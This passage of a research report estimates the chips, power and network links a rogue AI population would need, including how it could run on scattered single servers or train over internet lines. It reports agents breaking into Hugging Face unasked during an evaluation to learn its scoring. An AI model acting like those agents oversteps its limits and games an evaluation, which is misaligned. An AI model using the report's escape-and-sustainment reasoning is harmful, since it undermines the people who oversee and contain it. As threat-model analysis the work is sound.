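Most of these results assume full racks, good software and thousands of agents. An operator with a single server would do much worse. In July 2026, the Belgian chip research centre imec tested several self-hosted systems on 64 coding tasks. A server with eight B300 GPUs ran 16 sessions of Kimi K3 at once and produced 122 tokens a second in total, fewer than eight per session (*How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, 2026).

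The median task took 38 minutes, about eight times as long as with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Kimi K3 solved 86% of the tasks, compared with 62.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, though imec warns that the tasks may have been in Kimi K3's training data.

If each B300 needs as much power as a GPU in a GB200 rack, the server needs about 21 kilowatts of facility power, or 1.3 kilowatts per session. A median task would then use about 0.8 kilowatt-hours. A thousand sessions would need 63 servers, with about 500 GPUs, and about 1.3 megawatts. Speeding them all up to 35 tokens a second at the same efficiency would take about 6 megawatts.

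Limited memory explains part of the poor result. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 of the server's 2.3 terabytes, which limits the space for caches. GLM-5.2, a smaller open-weight model, ran 24 sessions on eight B200s, even though they have a third less memory. Because the batch was small, each read of the weights also served only a few agents.

Software was probably another reason, because imec ran Kimi K3 in the month of its release, before developers had much time to optimise their programs for it. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists a later test in which a single Kimi K3 agent received 220 tokens a second on B300s, more than all 16 of imec's sessions together. Such a test measures speed only while the model is writing, and not while the agent runs tools, but the difference is still large.

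Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) gives two examples of how much software and the links between GPUs affect output. Between February and May 2026, three changes to an open-source program raised one AMD chip's output from 192 to 3,660 tokens a second on the same model. SemiAnalysis found that a B200 produced 941 tokens a second in an eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a 72-GPU rack. A rogue AI could download the better software for free, but it would have to obtain a whole rack to get the second improvement.

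Small operators often leave their hardware idle. imec cites average GPU utilisation of 15 to 22% for companies that run models for their own developers, who mostly work in the daytime. A population of agents could work through the night and avoid most of this idle time.

The same figures can be expressed as energy per token, in joules (one joule is one watt for one second). These values include the facility's overhead.

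| System | Joules per output token | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack, 8,000-token inputs | 0.5 | Epoch AI's calculation |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on a GB300 rack | at least 1.3 | Measured GPU power, plus estimated overhead |
| Kimi K2.6 on GB200 and GB300 racks, 128,000-token inputs, no reuse | 18 | Epoch AI's calculation |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200s | at least 31 | Measured GPU power, plus estimated overhead |
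| Kimi K3 on one server with eight B300s | 175 | imec's measured output, estimated power |

The two DeepSeek figures are minimums because they assume that every agent writes 30 tokens a second without a break. The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 350. A larger model and longer contexts explain some of the gap, but a rogue AI with only scattered single servers could still expect to run considerably fewer agents per megawatt.

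Our World in Data's figure of 50 watt-hours for a long agent request offers a rough check. An agent would use that much in about three hours at 17 watts, or about 12 minutes at 240 watts. Many long requests take minutes rather than hours, so 240 watts seems closer to ordinary use.

### How many agents the world's chips could run

Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) also estimates how many agents all the AI chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run. It starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, because the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. It then converts the shipments into GB300-equivalents and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run.

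The number of agents depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates about 30 to 170 million agents for frontier models, with 30 to 60 million for Claude Fable 5. The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 1.9 billion. Working day and night, the frontier agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees.

The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro uses serving benchmarks. Nvidia reported 57.5 agents per GPU, so 1.9 billion agents would need 33 million GB300-equivalents. The range for frontier models implies only one to five agents per GPU, with Claude Fable 5 at the low end. If a GB300 needs about 2.7 kilowatts of facility power, the same as a GPU in a GB200 rack, each frontier agent would use 0.5 to 2.7 kilowatts.

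Running all those chips would take almost 90 gigawatts, around three times what AI data centres in the United States may need by late 2027. Li and Bye caution that data-centre construction could delay the use of some of the hardware.

The estimates for frontier models are less certain than the one for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because developers do not publish the models' sizes or how many agents they run on each chip. In May, Epoch AI compared prices instead. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5's output as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K2.6's. Epoch AI guessed that half of OpenAI's price was profit and that Moonshot AI sold its model close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 would cost nearly four times as much to run as Kimi K2.6.

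A factor of four is much smaller than the factor of 11 to about 60 that separates DeepSeek V4 Pro from the frontier models in the October estimate. The two comparisons involve different models, so both could be right. But one agent per chip may be too pessimistic for many frontier models, so it is better treated as a high estimate of the chips each agent needs than as a typical one.

### Megawatts and chips for three populations

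The table uses three levels of power per agent. In the low case, agents run Kimi K2.6 with short inputs at 17 watts each, or about 60,000 agents per megawatt. In the middle case, they run the same model with 128,000 tokens in context and reuse their caches, at 240 watts each, or about 4,200 agents per megawatt. In the high case, each agent runs a large frontier model and takes up a whole GPU, at 2.7 kilowatts, or about 370 agents per megawatt.

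The last column compares each population with the 150 megawatts at the site where xAI trained Grok 4 on at least 100,000 H100s. The chips in the table are GB200s or GB300s.

| Agents | Case | Facility power | Chips | Compared with training Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Low | 0.19 MW | 72 (one rack) | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | Middle | 0.24 MW | 90 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | High | 2.7 MW | 1,000 | 2% |
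| 100,000 | Low | 1.7 MW | 630 | 1% |
| 100,000 | Middle | 24 MW | 9,000 | 16% |
| 100,000 | High | 270 MW | 100,000 | 1.8 times |
| 10 million | Low | 170 MW | 63,000 | 1.1 times |
| 10 million | Middle | 2,400 MW | 900,000 | 16 times |
| 10 million | High | 27,000 MW | 10 million | 180 times |

A thousand agents would fit in a modest facility in every case. A hundred thousand would need anywhere from a few racks to a site larger than the one that trained Grok 4. Ten million would need a facility as large as those used for frontier training runs even in the low case, and twice the power of Amazon's New Carlisle campus in the middle case. The number of agents a rogue AI would need depends on what an hour of each agent's work is worth.

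The middle case is the most useful guide to a rogue population that runs an open-weight model on recent hardware. It allows for long contexts, and its 240 watts is six times what the DeepSeek V4 Pro benchmark implies for shorter ones. The high case fits an AI that has stolen a very large model, or one that must run on older chips or scattered servers.

All these figures are likely to fall. Stewart reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year over the past three years, through a combination of smaller models, better software and cheaper hardware. A rogue population with a fixed set of chips could still switch to smaller models and update its software.

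Testing a full rack running Kimi K3 for agents with more than 100,000 tokens in context, while metering the whole facility's power, would narrow the range most. It would replace the assumptions about model size, cache reuse and overhead with one measurement. Artificial Analysis already tests Kimi K3, but its main result is now total throughput per megawatt of GPU power, which counts cached input along with the tokens an agent generates. Reporting output tokens separately, with the number of agents and the facility's power, would show whether 100,000 agents need closer to 20 megawatts or 200.

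## How much computation an agent needs to do useful work

Researchers estimate how many tokens a model has to write to do as much work as a person does in a working day. They use this estimate to convert a number of agents into an equivalent number of human workers, because a facility that runs 4,000 agents does not necessarily do the work of 4,000 people.

### Tokens in a working day

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), Epoch AI first estimated how much text OpenAI's models could produce. OpenAI then had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, which could perform roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day at realistic utilisation. GPT-5, its leading model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate, based on the number of messages ChatGPT sends, gave about 20 trillion. Epoch AI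 combined the two to get a median of 19 trillion.

Dividing this total by the tokens in one person's working day gives an estimate of how many digital workers OpenAI could have deployed. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens over eight hours. If each of GPT-5's tokens were worth as much as a token of human thought, the estimate would be 80 million workers.

Epoch AI also tried converting tokens into workers based on finished work. METR gives AI systems software tasks that it has timed people doing. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour working day. That gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining both methods gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to about 300 million.

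The result applies only to tasks that AI could already do. If a model cannot do a task at all, extra copies do not help, and most human jobs include some such tasks. Epoch AI therefore did not claim that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

An agent that writes 35 tokens a second around the clock, or about 3 million a day, does the work of 12 or 13 people based on the speed of human thought, or of 0.4 to 4 people based on METR's tasks. Jason Li of Epoch AI, whose estimate Stewart reports, converts agents into employees by hours alone, so he counts every agent as a little over four people regardless of how much it gets done.

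How much an agent gets done with a given amount of computation also depends on the kind of work. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an article on a personal blog, estimates that agents produce 10 to 100 times as much as humans when writing code and documents. When they click through ordinary desktop programs, they are no faster than people and often slower, because they take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. A rogue population that mostly wrote software or messages would therefore get much more work done per megawatt than one that mostly filled in website forms.

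### What agents cost at OpenAI

The argument that the first highly capable AIs will be few depends on hard tasks taking far more computation than ordinary ones. Greenblatt illustrated the argument with an AI that costs ten times as much as a human expert. Some of the best public evidence on how much computation hard tasks take comes from OpenAI's research staff, who use frontier agents for difficult work every day.

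OpenAI found that the median member of its research department generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The median during October was $2,400 a day, which would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, according to a figure OpenAI published in November and The Rundown AI reported in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

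These are the prices outside customers would pay, so OpenAI's own costs are lower. The amounts also depend on how many agents each person runs. In October, agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 gives about $420 per eight-hour day of agent work, or $53 an hour. The true average is probably higher, because a few very heavy users raise average running time much more than median spending. Even so, it is far below the $3,000 an hour in Greenblatt's example.

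OpenAI's survey of 101 people gives a rough idea of what the agents' work was worth. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. On a team of ten, the agents would then be worth about four people. Ten researchers use $24,000 of AI a day at the median rate, or $6,000 for each person the agents replace. If only the six remaining researchers used agents, the cost would be $3,600 a day for each person replaced.

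Over an eight-hour day, that is $450 to $750 an hour, or 1.5 to 2.5 times the $300 that Greenblatt assumed for a human expert. By this measure the agents cost more than the people they would replace, but much less than ten times as much. The comparison is loose because the question was hypothetical and the respondents were valuing agents that worked under their direction.

A fleet of 10,000 H100-equivalents costs about $480,000 a day at $2 an hour each. At OpenAI's list prices, that would buy the work of 80 to 130 researchers. If half of the list price is profit, as Epoch AI guessed for GPT-5.5, the fleet could do the work of 160 to 260. These figures are much closer to the 27 people that Greenblatt's assumptions gave for the same fleet than to the 11,000 from the earlier example with ten times as many tokens as a person.

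They can also be converted into tokens. By Epoch AI's figures, a million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $60, including the cost of the text the agent reads. At that price, one researcher's working day takes 60 to 100 million tokens. The table applies each conversion to a megawatt running 4,200 agents at 240 watts each. This is the middle case for an open-weight model with long contexts.

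| Basis | Tokens per human workday | Workers per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 53,000 |
| GPT-5 on METR's software tasks | 0.8–8 million | 1,600–16,000 |
| OpenAI staff's valuation of their agents | 60–100 million | 130–210 |

If each agent ran a large frontier model and needed 2.7 kilowatts, the figure in the last row would fall to between 11 and 19 workers per megawatt. The calculation from dollars gives 5 to 16 per megawatt for a fleet of actual H100s, so the two estimates roughly agree.

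The last row is the most relevant for a rogue population that has to do research, such as improving its own model. The middle row suits well-defined jobs with a clear test of success, which may include many kinds of hacking. The first row seems to fit almost no work, except perhaps translation, which GPT-5 does with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

### Where more tokens do not help

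Agents at OpenAI still fail often. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both rates had risen sharply since March, though The Rundown AI notes that researchers may also have got better at choosing what to delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, according to Udinmwen, but failed at three quarters of complex coding tasks for inference systems.

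An agent with a 35% success rate would need about three times as much computation per success if its failures were random, but it may fail every time for the same reason. It also has to recognise which attempt worked. OpenAI's researchers could often do this for their agents. In September OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Without such supervisors, a rogue population would have to use more tokens to check its own work or accept more mistakes.

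Extra tokens seem to have brought less than proportional gains in research. *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a comment on the November figures, notes that OpenAI researchers' token use had risen by about 900% since July, while experiments per researcher had barely grown. Experiments need their own chips, so a chip shortage may explain this better than any weakness in the agents. A small rogue site would reach that chip limit much sooner.

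Prices across the whole market show a similar pattern. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected about 21,000 posted prices for more than 3,000 models. Prices per token fell, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Buyers presumably got better results for their money.

### How quickly a hard task becomes an ordinary one

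The cost of doing the same task equally well has dropped much faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

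Roodman and Bye measured the price per question, so their figures account for models that charge less per token but need more tokens to answer. Their result is compatible with Zhu's flat price per task because they hold the level of performance constant, while people who buy AI tend to move to stronger models and harder problems.

Suppose an ordinary task takes 1 million tokens and a hard one takes 100 million. One agent writing 35 tokens a second would need 33 days for the hard task, so an operator would have to split it among many agents. At 240 watts per agent, the ordinary task uses about 1.9 kilowatt-hours and the hard one uses about 190. A ten-megawatt site could complete about 126,000 ordinary tasks a day, or 1,260 hard ones.

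If costs fall by a factor of k each year, the time until the hard task costs what the ordinary one does now is:

years = log(100) / log(k)

With k = 13, this is 1.8 years, or about 22 months. The answer depends on which estimate of k is right:

| Estimate | Fall per year | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| CatalystNeuro | 30-fold | 16 months |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 22 months |
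| Denain | 5- to 10-fold | 2 to 3 years |
| Roodman and Bye, two years after a level is first reached | 4.7-fold | 3 years |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 6 years |

The consultancy CatalystNeuro's blog post *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* uses Artificial Analysis' measurements of cost per task. Denain's range comes from an exchange with the philosopher Toby Ord, who had argued that the high inference costs of reasoning models would persist. According to the summary in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Denain agreed that reinforcement learning leads models to use more inference, but thought Ord had greatly underestimated how fast the cost of each capability falls.

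Zhu's figure is much lower, probably because it reflects prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye count only the cheapest model that reaches the score. A rogue population could switch to the cheapest model available, so Roodman and Bye's method suits it better, provided developers publish the weights of efficient models. Zhu's result is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed it by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the total decline.

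Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra for it. If so, part of the early drop comes from lower profits, which saves customers money but does not increase the work done per megawatt.

Cheaper hardware accounts for another part of the gain, which a site that keeps its old chips doesn't get. If better chips contribute a 1.4-fold improvement each year, in line with the trend in energy efficiency, the remaining gain is about ninefold. The cost of the hard task on the same equipment would then take 25 months to fall to that of the ordinary task, assuming none of the remaining gain came from lower profits.

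Benchmarks may also overstate how quickly the cost of useful work is falling. One reader of the article commented that a company using agents for open-ended work also pays for retries, checking and human approval, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly. This seems right for work that is hard to check. A long break-in attempt or a fraud has an obvious test of success, so its cost may follow the benchmarks more closely.

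The argument for scarcity therefore holds for tasks AI has only recently learned to do. At any moment, the hardest work will take a lot of computation, and only an operator with a very large amount of hardware will be able to do much of it. Two years later, a modest site may be able to do the same work, but the leading developers will by then be using large amounts of computation on something harder. Their lead matters a great deal if the rogue population has to outdo them, and much less if the older skill is already dangerous.

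### Two populations of about a thousand agents

Conversions from tokens to workers remain abstract, but in 2026 two groups of agents of roughly known size did something that outsiders could examine.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They appeared to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

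In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists have adapted to edit genes, but by early October nobody knew what the new system did.

Credit for this discovery is in dispute. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, who called it essentially the same finding as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

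The table estimates the power each population would have drawn, using the three levels of facility power per agent.

| Population | At 17 W each | At 240 W each | At 2.7 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 agents in contact in July | 20 kW | 290 kW | 3.2 MW |
| 700 agents that joined the attack | 12 kW | 170 kW | 1.9 MW |
| 950 agents in the DNA search | 16 kW | 230 kW | 2.6 MW |

The last column, which assumes one GPU per agent, is probably the closest because both companies were running large frontier models, though each agent may have needed less. At one GPU per agent, the July population would have filled 17 racks of 72 GPUs, and a ten-megawatt facility could run three such populations at once. The DNA search would have used at most 54 megawatt-hours, about as much electricity as five American homes use in a year. These figures exclude the ordinary processors on which the agents ran their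 tools and searched the databases.

Over 21 hours, 950 agents put in about 20,000 hours of work, or about ten years for one full-time employee. A very large search suits this many agents because they can look through different parts of the data without waiting for one another. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the search shows how fast agents can carry out an idea that people gave them, but is weaker evidence that they can choose a promising question themselves.

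The July incident is stronger evidence of what a modest amount of computing can do. About 700 agents, on hardware that would have fitted in a single room, broke into a real company's systems without being asked. After finding that agents had compromised its own research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training and, by its own account, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Many rogue populations would face a similar response.

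The developers of both populations supplied the chips, the electricity and the model, so the agents never had to earn money, rent a server or replace a broken one. The DNA search also lasted less than a day. An agent that makes a serious mistake once a week could do well in a run that short and still ruin a population that had to last a year. Both cases became known because something remarkable happened. Companies routinely run large groups of agents, and the groups that achieve nothing of interest don't make the news.

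### Measurements that would narrow the range

In the middle case, a ten-megawatt site could generate about 127 billion tokens a day. If agents without human help need 10 million tokens to match a skilled person's working day, those at the site would do the work of nearly 13,000 people. If they need a billion, they would do the work of about 130. A rogue population equivalent to 13,000 people might be dangerous on a modest site, but if agents need a billion tokens each, it would probably take a much larger facility to achieve anything comparable.

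Developers already have most of the data needed to tell these cases apart. OpenAI sorts its agents' tasks by how long a person would take to do them, and records which tasks succeed and how often someone steps in. If it also published the number of tokens used per successful task, including tokens used in failed attempts and excluding tasks where a person helped, outsiders could replace the survey-based estimate with a direct one. Publishing the energy used per successful task would be even better, because prices include profit.

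Researchers could test whether scarcity lasts by taking a fixed set of long tasks that only the most expensive agents can complete today and repeating them every few months with the best open-weight models on the same rack. If the computation needed for long tasks fell 13-fold a year, a task that now needs 100 times more than a small site can supply would come within reach in under two years. If it fell only twofold a year, this would take more than six years.

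Testing whether a population of agents can keep itself running requires a different experiment. Researchers could give the population a megawatt of computing for several months inside a sealed simulation of the economy, charge it a realistic rent for its chips, and let it look for paid work. The researchers would record whether its income covered the rent, and whether the agents noticed and repaired their own mistakes before the money ran out.

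## Which parts of the work need fast links between chips

How far apart the chips running a population of agents could be depends on how much data they have to exchange and how quickly it has to arrive.

### Link speeds from the rack to the home

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts the speed of links between chips in one server at hundreds of gigabytes a second, and of links between servers at tens of gigabytes a second. *Compute Can't Handle the Truth* (Jung, 2025) notes that the fastest links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, reach no further than a rack. Between buildings and cities, large companies lay their own optical fibre, while smaller operators use the internet.

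Network engineers measure speed in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. The table gives each link's typical speed and the time it takes to move 2 terabytes. Most of the speeds come from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, and the home upload speed comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

| Link | Speed | Time for 2 terabytes |
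|---|---|---|
| Between GPUs in a server or a GB200 rack | Thousands of Gbit/s | A few seconds |
| One GPU's port to the rest of the building | 400 Gbit/s | 40 seconds |
| All 72 ports of a rack together | 28.8 Tbit/s | 0.6 seconds |
| One pair of private fibres between sites | 51 Tbit/s | 0.3 seconds |
| MAREA, a transatlantic cable | 200 Tbit/s | 0.08 seconds |
| Business internet line | 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes |
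| Home internet upload | 60 Mbit/s | 3 days |

Distance also adds delay. Inside a data centre, a message arrives within microseconds. Light in a fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, and a round trip over the internet takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

### Why every training step ends in an exchange

The simplest way to divide a training run is data parallelism, in which each group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. The groups average their corrections to the model's weights before the next step. Otherwise the copies would diverge, and the run would produce several poorly trained models.

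Each weight has one correction, so the data exchanged is as large as the model. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per correction, that is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. A common method passes the data around a ring of sites in both directions, so each link carries about 16 terabits each way.

If a step takes five seconds and the exchange can add at most 5% to that, the link has to deliver 16 terabits in a quarter of a second, or 64 terabits a second. If the exchange can run entirely while the chips compute, 3.2 terabits a second is enough. One or two pairs of fibres could carry either rate. A 10-gigabit business line would take 27 minutes to complete the exchange for each step. DeepSeek-V3's training took about 235,000 steps, and that many exchanges would take 12 years on such a line.

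Large runs also divide the model itself, which creates even more traffic within each group. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s and split the work in four ways at once, with the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. Jung cites industry estimates that communication takes 35 to 70% of training time in large deployments. Jung's company sells technology for connecting chips, so the upper end deserves some caution.

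A training run is also fragile because it has to wait for every participant. Avraham and colleagues note that Llama 3's training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours.

Epoch AI argued in October 2025 that a frontier training run could be spread across many sites, though many people in the field had concluded that it needs one campus. Its plan describes a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity and connected by a 4,800-kilometre fibre ring. The model would have 72 trillion parameters. After every five seconds of computing, the sites would exchange data for about 220 milliseconds over links of 6 petabits a second. At worst, a 100-day run would take five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centres would cost to build. Google has already split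 a training run among nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. The plan is a good argument that training doesn't need one campus, but it offers little to an operator that wants to stay small or hidden, because even the smallest site would draw 300 megawatts and the fibre would need permits in several states.

### Training over ordinary internet lines

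An operator without private fibre has to send less data. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites average their changes. Rounding each change to four bits reduces the traffic further. For the trillion-parameter model, each exchange would then be half a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry in about seven minutes. Five hundred steps of five seconds take about 42 minutes, so each exchange could finish before the next one was due.

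Splitting training across more sites takes more computation to get the same result. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites suggests a factor of six.

*FoMoE* (2026) notes that most of these methods also need a full copy of the model at every site. At the usual 16 bytes of training memory per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of 200 H100s, which need about a third of a megawatt, so a one-megawatt site could take part but a home computer could not.

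Eight such sites have about 4,700 H100s in total. In about four weeks, they could supply the 2.1 million H100-hours needed to train Kimi K2, plus 50% more to make up for the loss in efficiency. This is an extrapolation, because at the end of 2025 the largest pretraining runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of Grok 4's computation, and at most a fifth of Kimi K2's. These runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI doubts that the groups behind them can gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade.

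Avraham and colleagues cut a model into seven stages and gave each machine only one, so no machine needed a full copy. They compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold, and machines with the same stage averaged a small part of their weights from time to time in the background. In 40 days, 330 contributors, most with consumer GPUs, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

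The pool achieved 63% of the efficiency of a centralised H100 cluster, which is impressive over such slow links. But its combined rated speed only matched about 40 H100s, so five servers in one room would have finished sooner. The experiment shows that volunteers can train a small model together, although a rogue population with even a few proper servers would gain nothing by copying their approach.

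Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better, because the machines that generate attempts at tasks can use weights that are a few training steps old. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run used more than 800 scattered machines to generate attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. These machines supplied four times as much computation as the ones that updated the weights. A rogue population could keep one small training cluster and have agents elsewhere send it records of their work.

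### The minimum hardware for one copy

During inference, only the chips that hold the same copy of the model need fast links to each other. For a given model, the precision of the weights largely determines how many chips each copy needs. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, puts the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 5.6 terabytes with 16 bits per weight and 1.4 terabytes with 4 bits.

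The actual files are somewhat larger. Kimi K3's take up 1.56 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3 from day zero* by Umans, a company that runs the model. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) gives the same figure for K3.1 Pro. The table adds two smaller models from a list by GMI Cloud, which rents out servers.

| Model | Total parameters | Memory for weights | Smallest listed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
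| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 500–550 GB | One server with 8 H100s (640 GB) |
| GLM-5.1 | 754 billion | about 750 GB | One server with 8 H200s (1,128 GB) |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | One server with 8 B300s (2,304 GB), or two with 8 B200s each (3,072 GB) |

A single server with eight B200s has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, 24 gigabytes less than Kimi K3 requires. If one server has enough memory for the model, the operator needs no fast links outside it. With older chips, the operator needs at least two servers and a fast network between them.

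That network has to be very fast. In tensor parallelism, a common way to divide a model, every chip holds a slice of every layer, and the chips typically combine their results twice per layer. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, so each token requires nearly 190 exchanges. vLLM reached 118 tokens a second on 16 chips, which leaves about 45 microseconds for each exchange and the accompanying arithmetic. If each exchange took 20 milliseconds over the internet, one token would take almost four seconds. vLLM's recipe for splitting the model this way across servers requires InfiniBand, a fast network for data centres.

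Even good links limit how much extra chips help. Doubling the number of GPUs from eight to 16 raised vLLM's speed for a single user only from 111 to 118 tokens a second.

### What a rack adds

None of these models needs a whole rack, but a rack can serve more agents per chip. Kimi K3's weights take up two thirds of the memory on a server with eight B300s, but about a ninth of the memory on a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs. Each GPU in the rack holds about 12 of the 896 experts in each layer, so it has fewer weights to read at each step and most of its memory is free for agents' caches. But the data for each token must travel to the GPUs that hold its 16 experts, and back, in almost every layer.

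SemiAnalysis compared a GB200 rack with servers containing B200s, using Kimi K2.6 and closely related models. When each user received 64 tokens a second, the rack produced 8,980 tokens a second per chip and the servers produced 3,754. At 103 tokens a second per user, the rack's advantage disappeared. vLLM's developers say that spreading a model's experts across many chips can limit the speed for each user, because the network becomes the bottleneck. Agents writing 35 tokens a second would probably benefit from the rack, so a rogue population that used separate servers might run fewer than half as many agents per chip as one that used racks.

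The two stages of inference can even run in different cities. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) describes sites that only process input and send the resulting KV caches to other sites, which write the output. With models that keep a fixed-size record in many of their layers, such as Kimi K3, a 10,000-GPU site would send out about 1.8 terabits a second, according to the paper. Private fibre can carry that easily. A small operator would have no reason to split the stages between sites, since one server can do both.

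### What separate groups of agents send each other

At about four bytes per token, an agent writing 35 tokens a second produces 1,120 bits of text a second. 100,000 agents produce 112 megabits a second, about as much as two home connections can upload.

A new site also needs the model's weights. Copying 1.4 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes about 19 minutes, and copying Kimi K3's actual files takes about 21. The operator only has to do this once for each model.

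Tools increase the traffic. If every agent loaded a three-megabyte web page each minute, it would use 400 kilobits a second, several hundred times as much as it uses to send its own writing. The 4,200 agents that one megawatt supports in the middle case would then need about 1.7 gigabits a second, which a business line could still carry. Agents that watched video, downloaded large programs or searched scientific databases would need more, but they could do much of that work on ordinary computers close to the data and send back only the results.

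Computation limits shared memory before bandwidth does. If each of 1,000 agents read everything the others wrote, each would receive 35,000 tokens a second. That is about a megabit a second, but it would fill a million-token context in less than half a minute. The agents would have to work from summaries and search their shared notes, both of which keep traffic low.

An agent can also move between sites. With 128,000 tokens in context, its KV cache might take up 4.5 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit line can send in about four seconds. Over a home connection the transfer would take ten minutes, but the agent could instead send the text, about half a megabyte, and the new site could rebuild the cache from it.

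A rogue population could therefore split up among many single-server sites and still cooperate nearly as well. It would mainly lose efficiency. At the rate of imec's single-server test, each agent would need about five times as much power as it would on well-run racks in the middle case.

### Splitting one copy across slow links

Spreading a single copy of the model over several sites is much harder. The usual approach is pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds several consecutive layers and sends its intermediate results to the next machine. This needs far fewer exchanges than tensor parallelism.

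*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter model distributed across three RTX 5090s, Nvidia's top consumer card. Communication took 18% of the time on a 45-gigabit network and 57% when the machines were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

Each machine sent the next one 416 kilobytes per step for 32 requests, or 13 kilobytes per token. At 35 tokens a second, each agent would use 3.6 megabits a second on every link, about 3,000 times the data rate of its text.

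Chen and colleagues then built BloomBee to reduce the delay. It compresses the data and divides each batch into smaller ones, so the GPUs can work on one while another is in transit. With links of 20 megabits a second, it produced 67 tokens a second in total, compared with 38 for an older system. On the 45-gigabit network it produced 117. This output was for 32 requests, so on the slow links each received about two tokens a second.

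Speculative decoding also works poorly over slow links, because the draft tokens have to travel between machines too. At 250 megabits a second, speculative decoding reduced output from 95 to 75 tokens a second.

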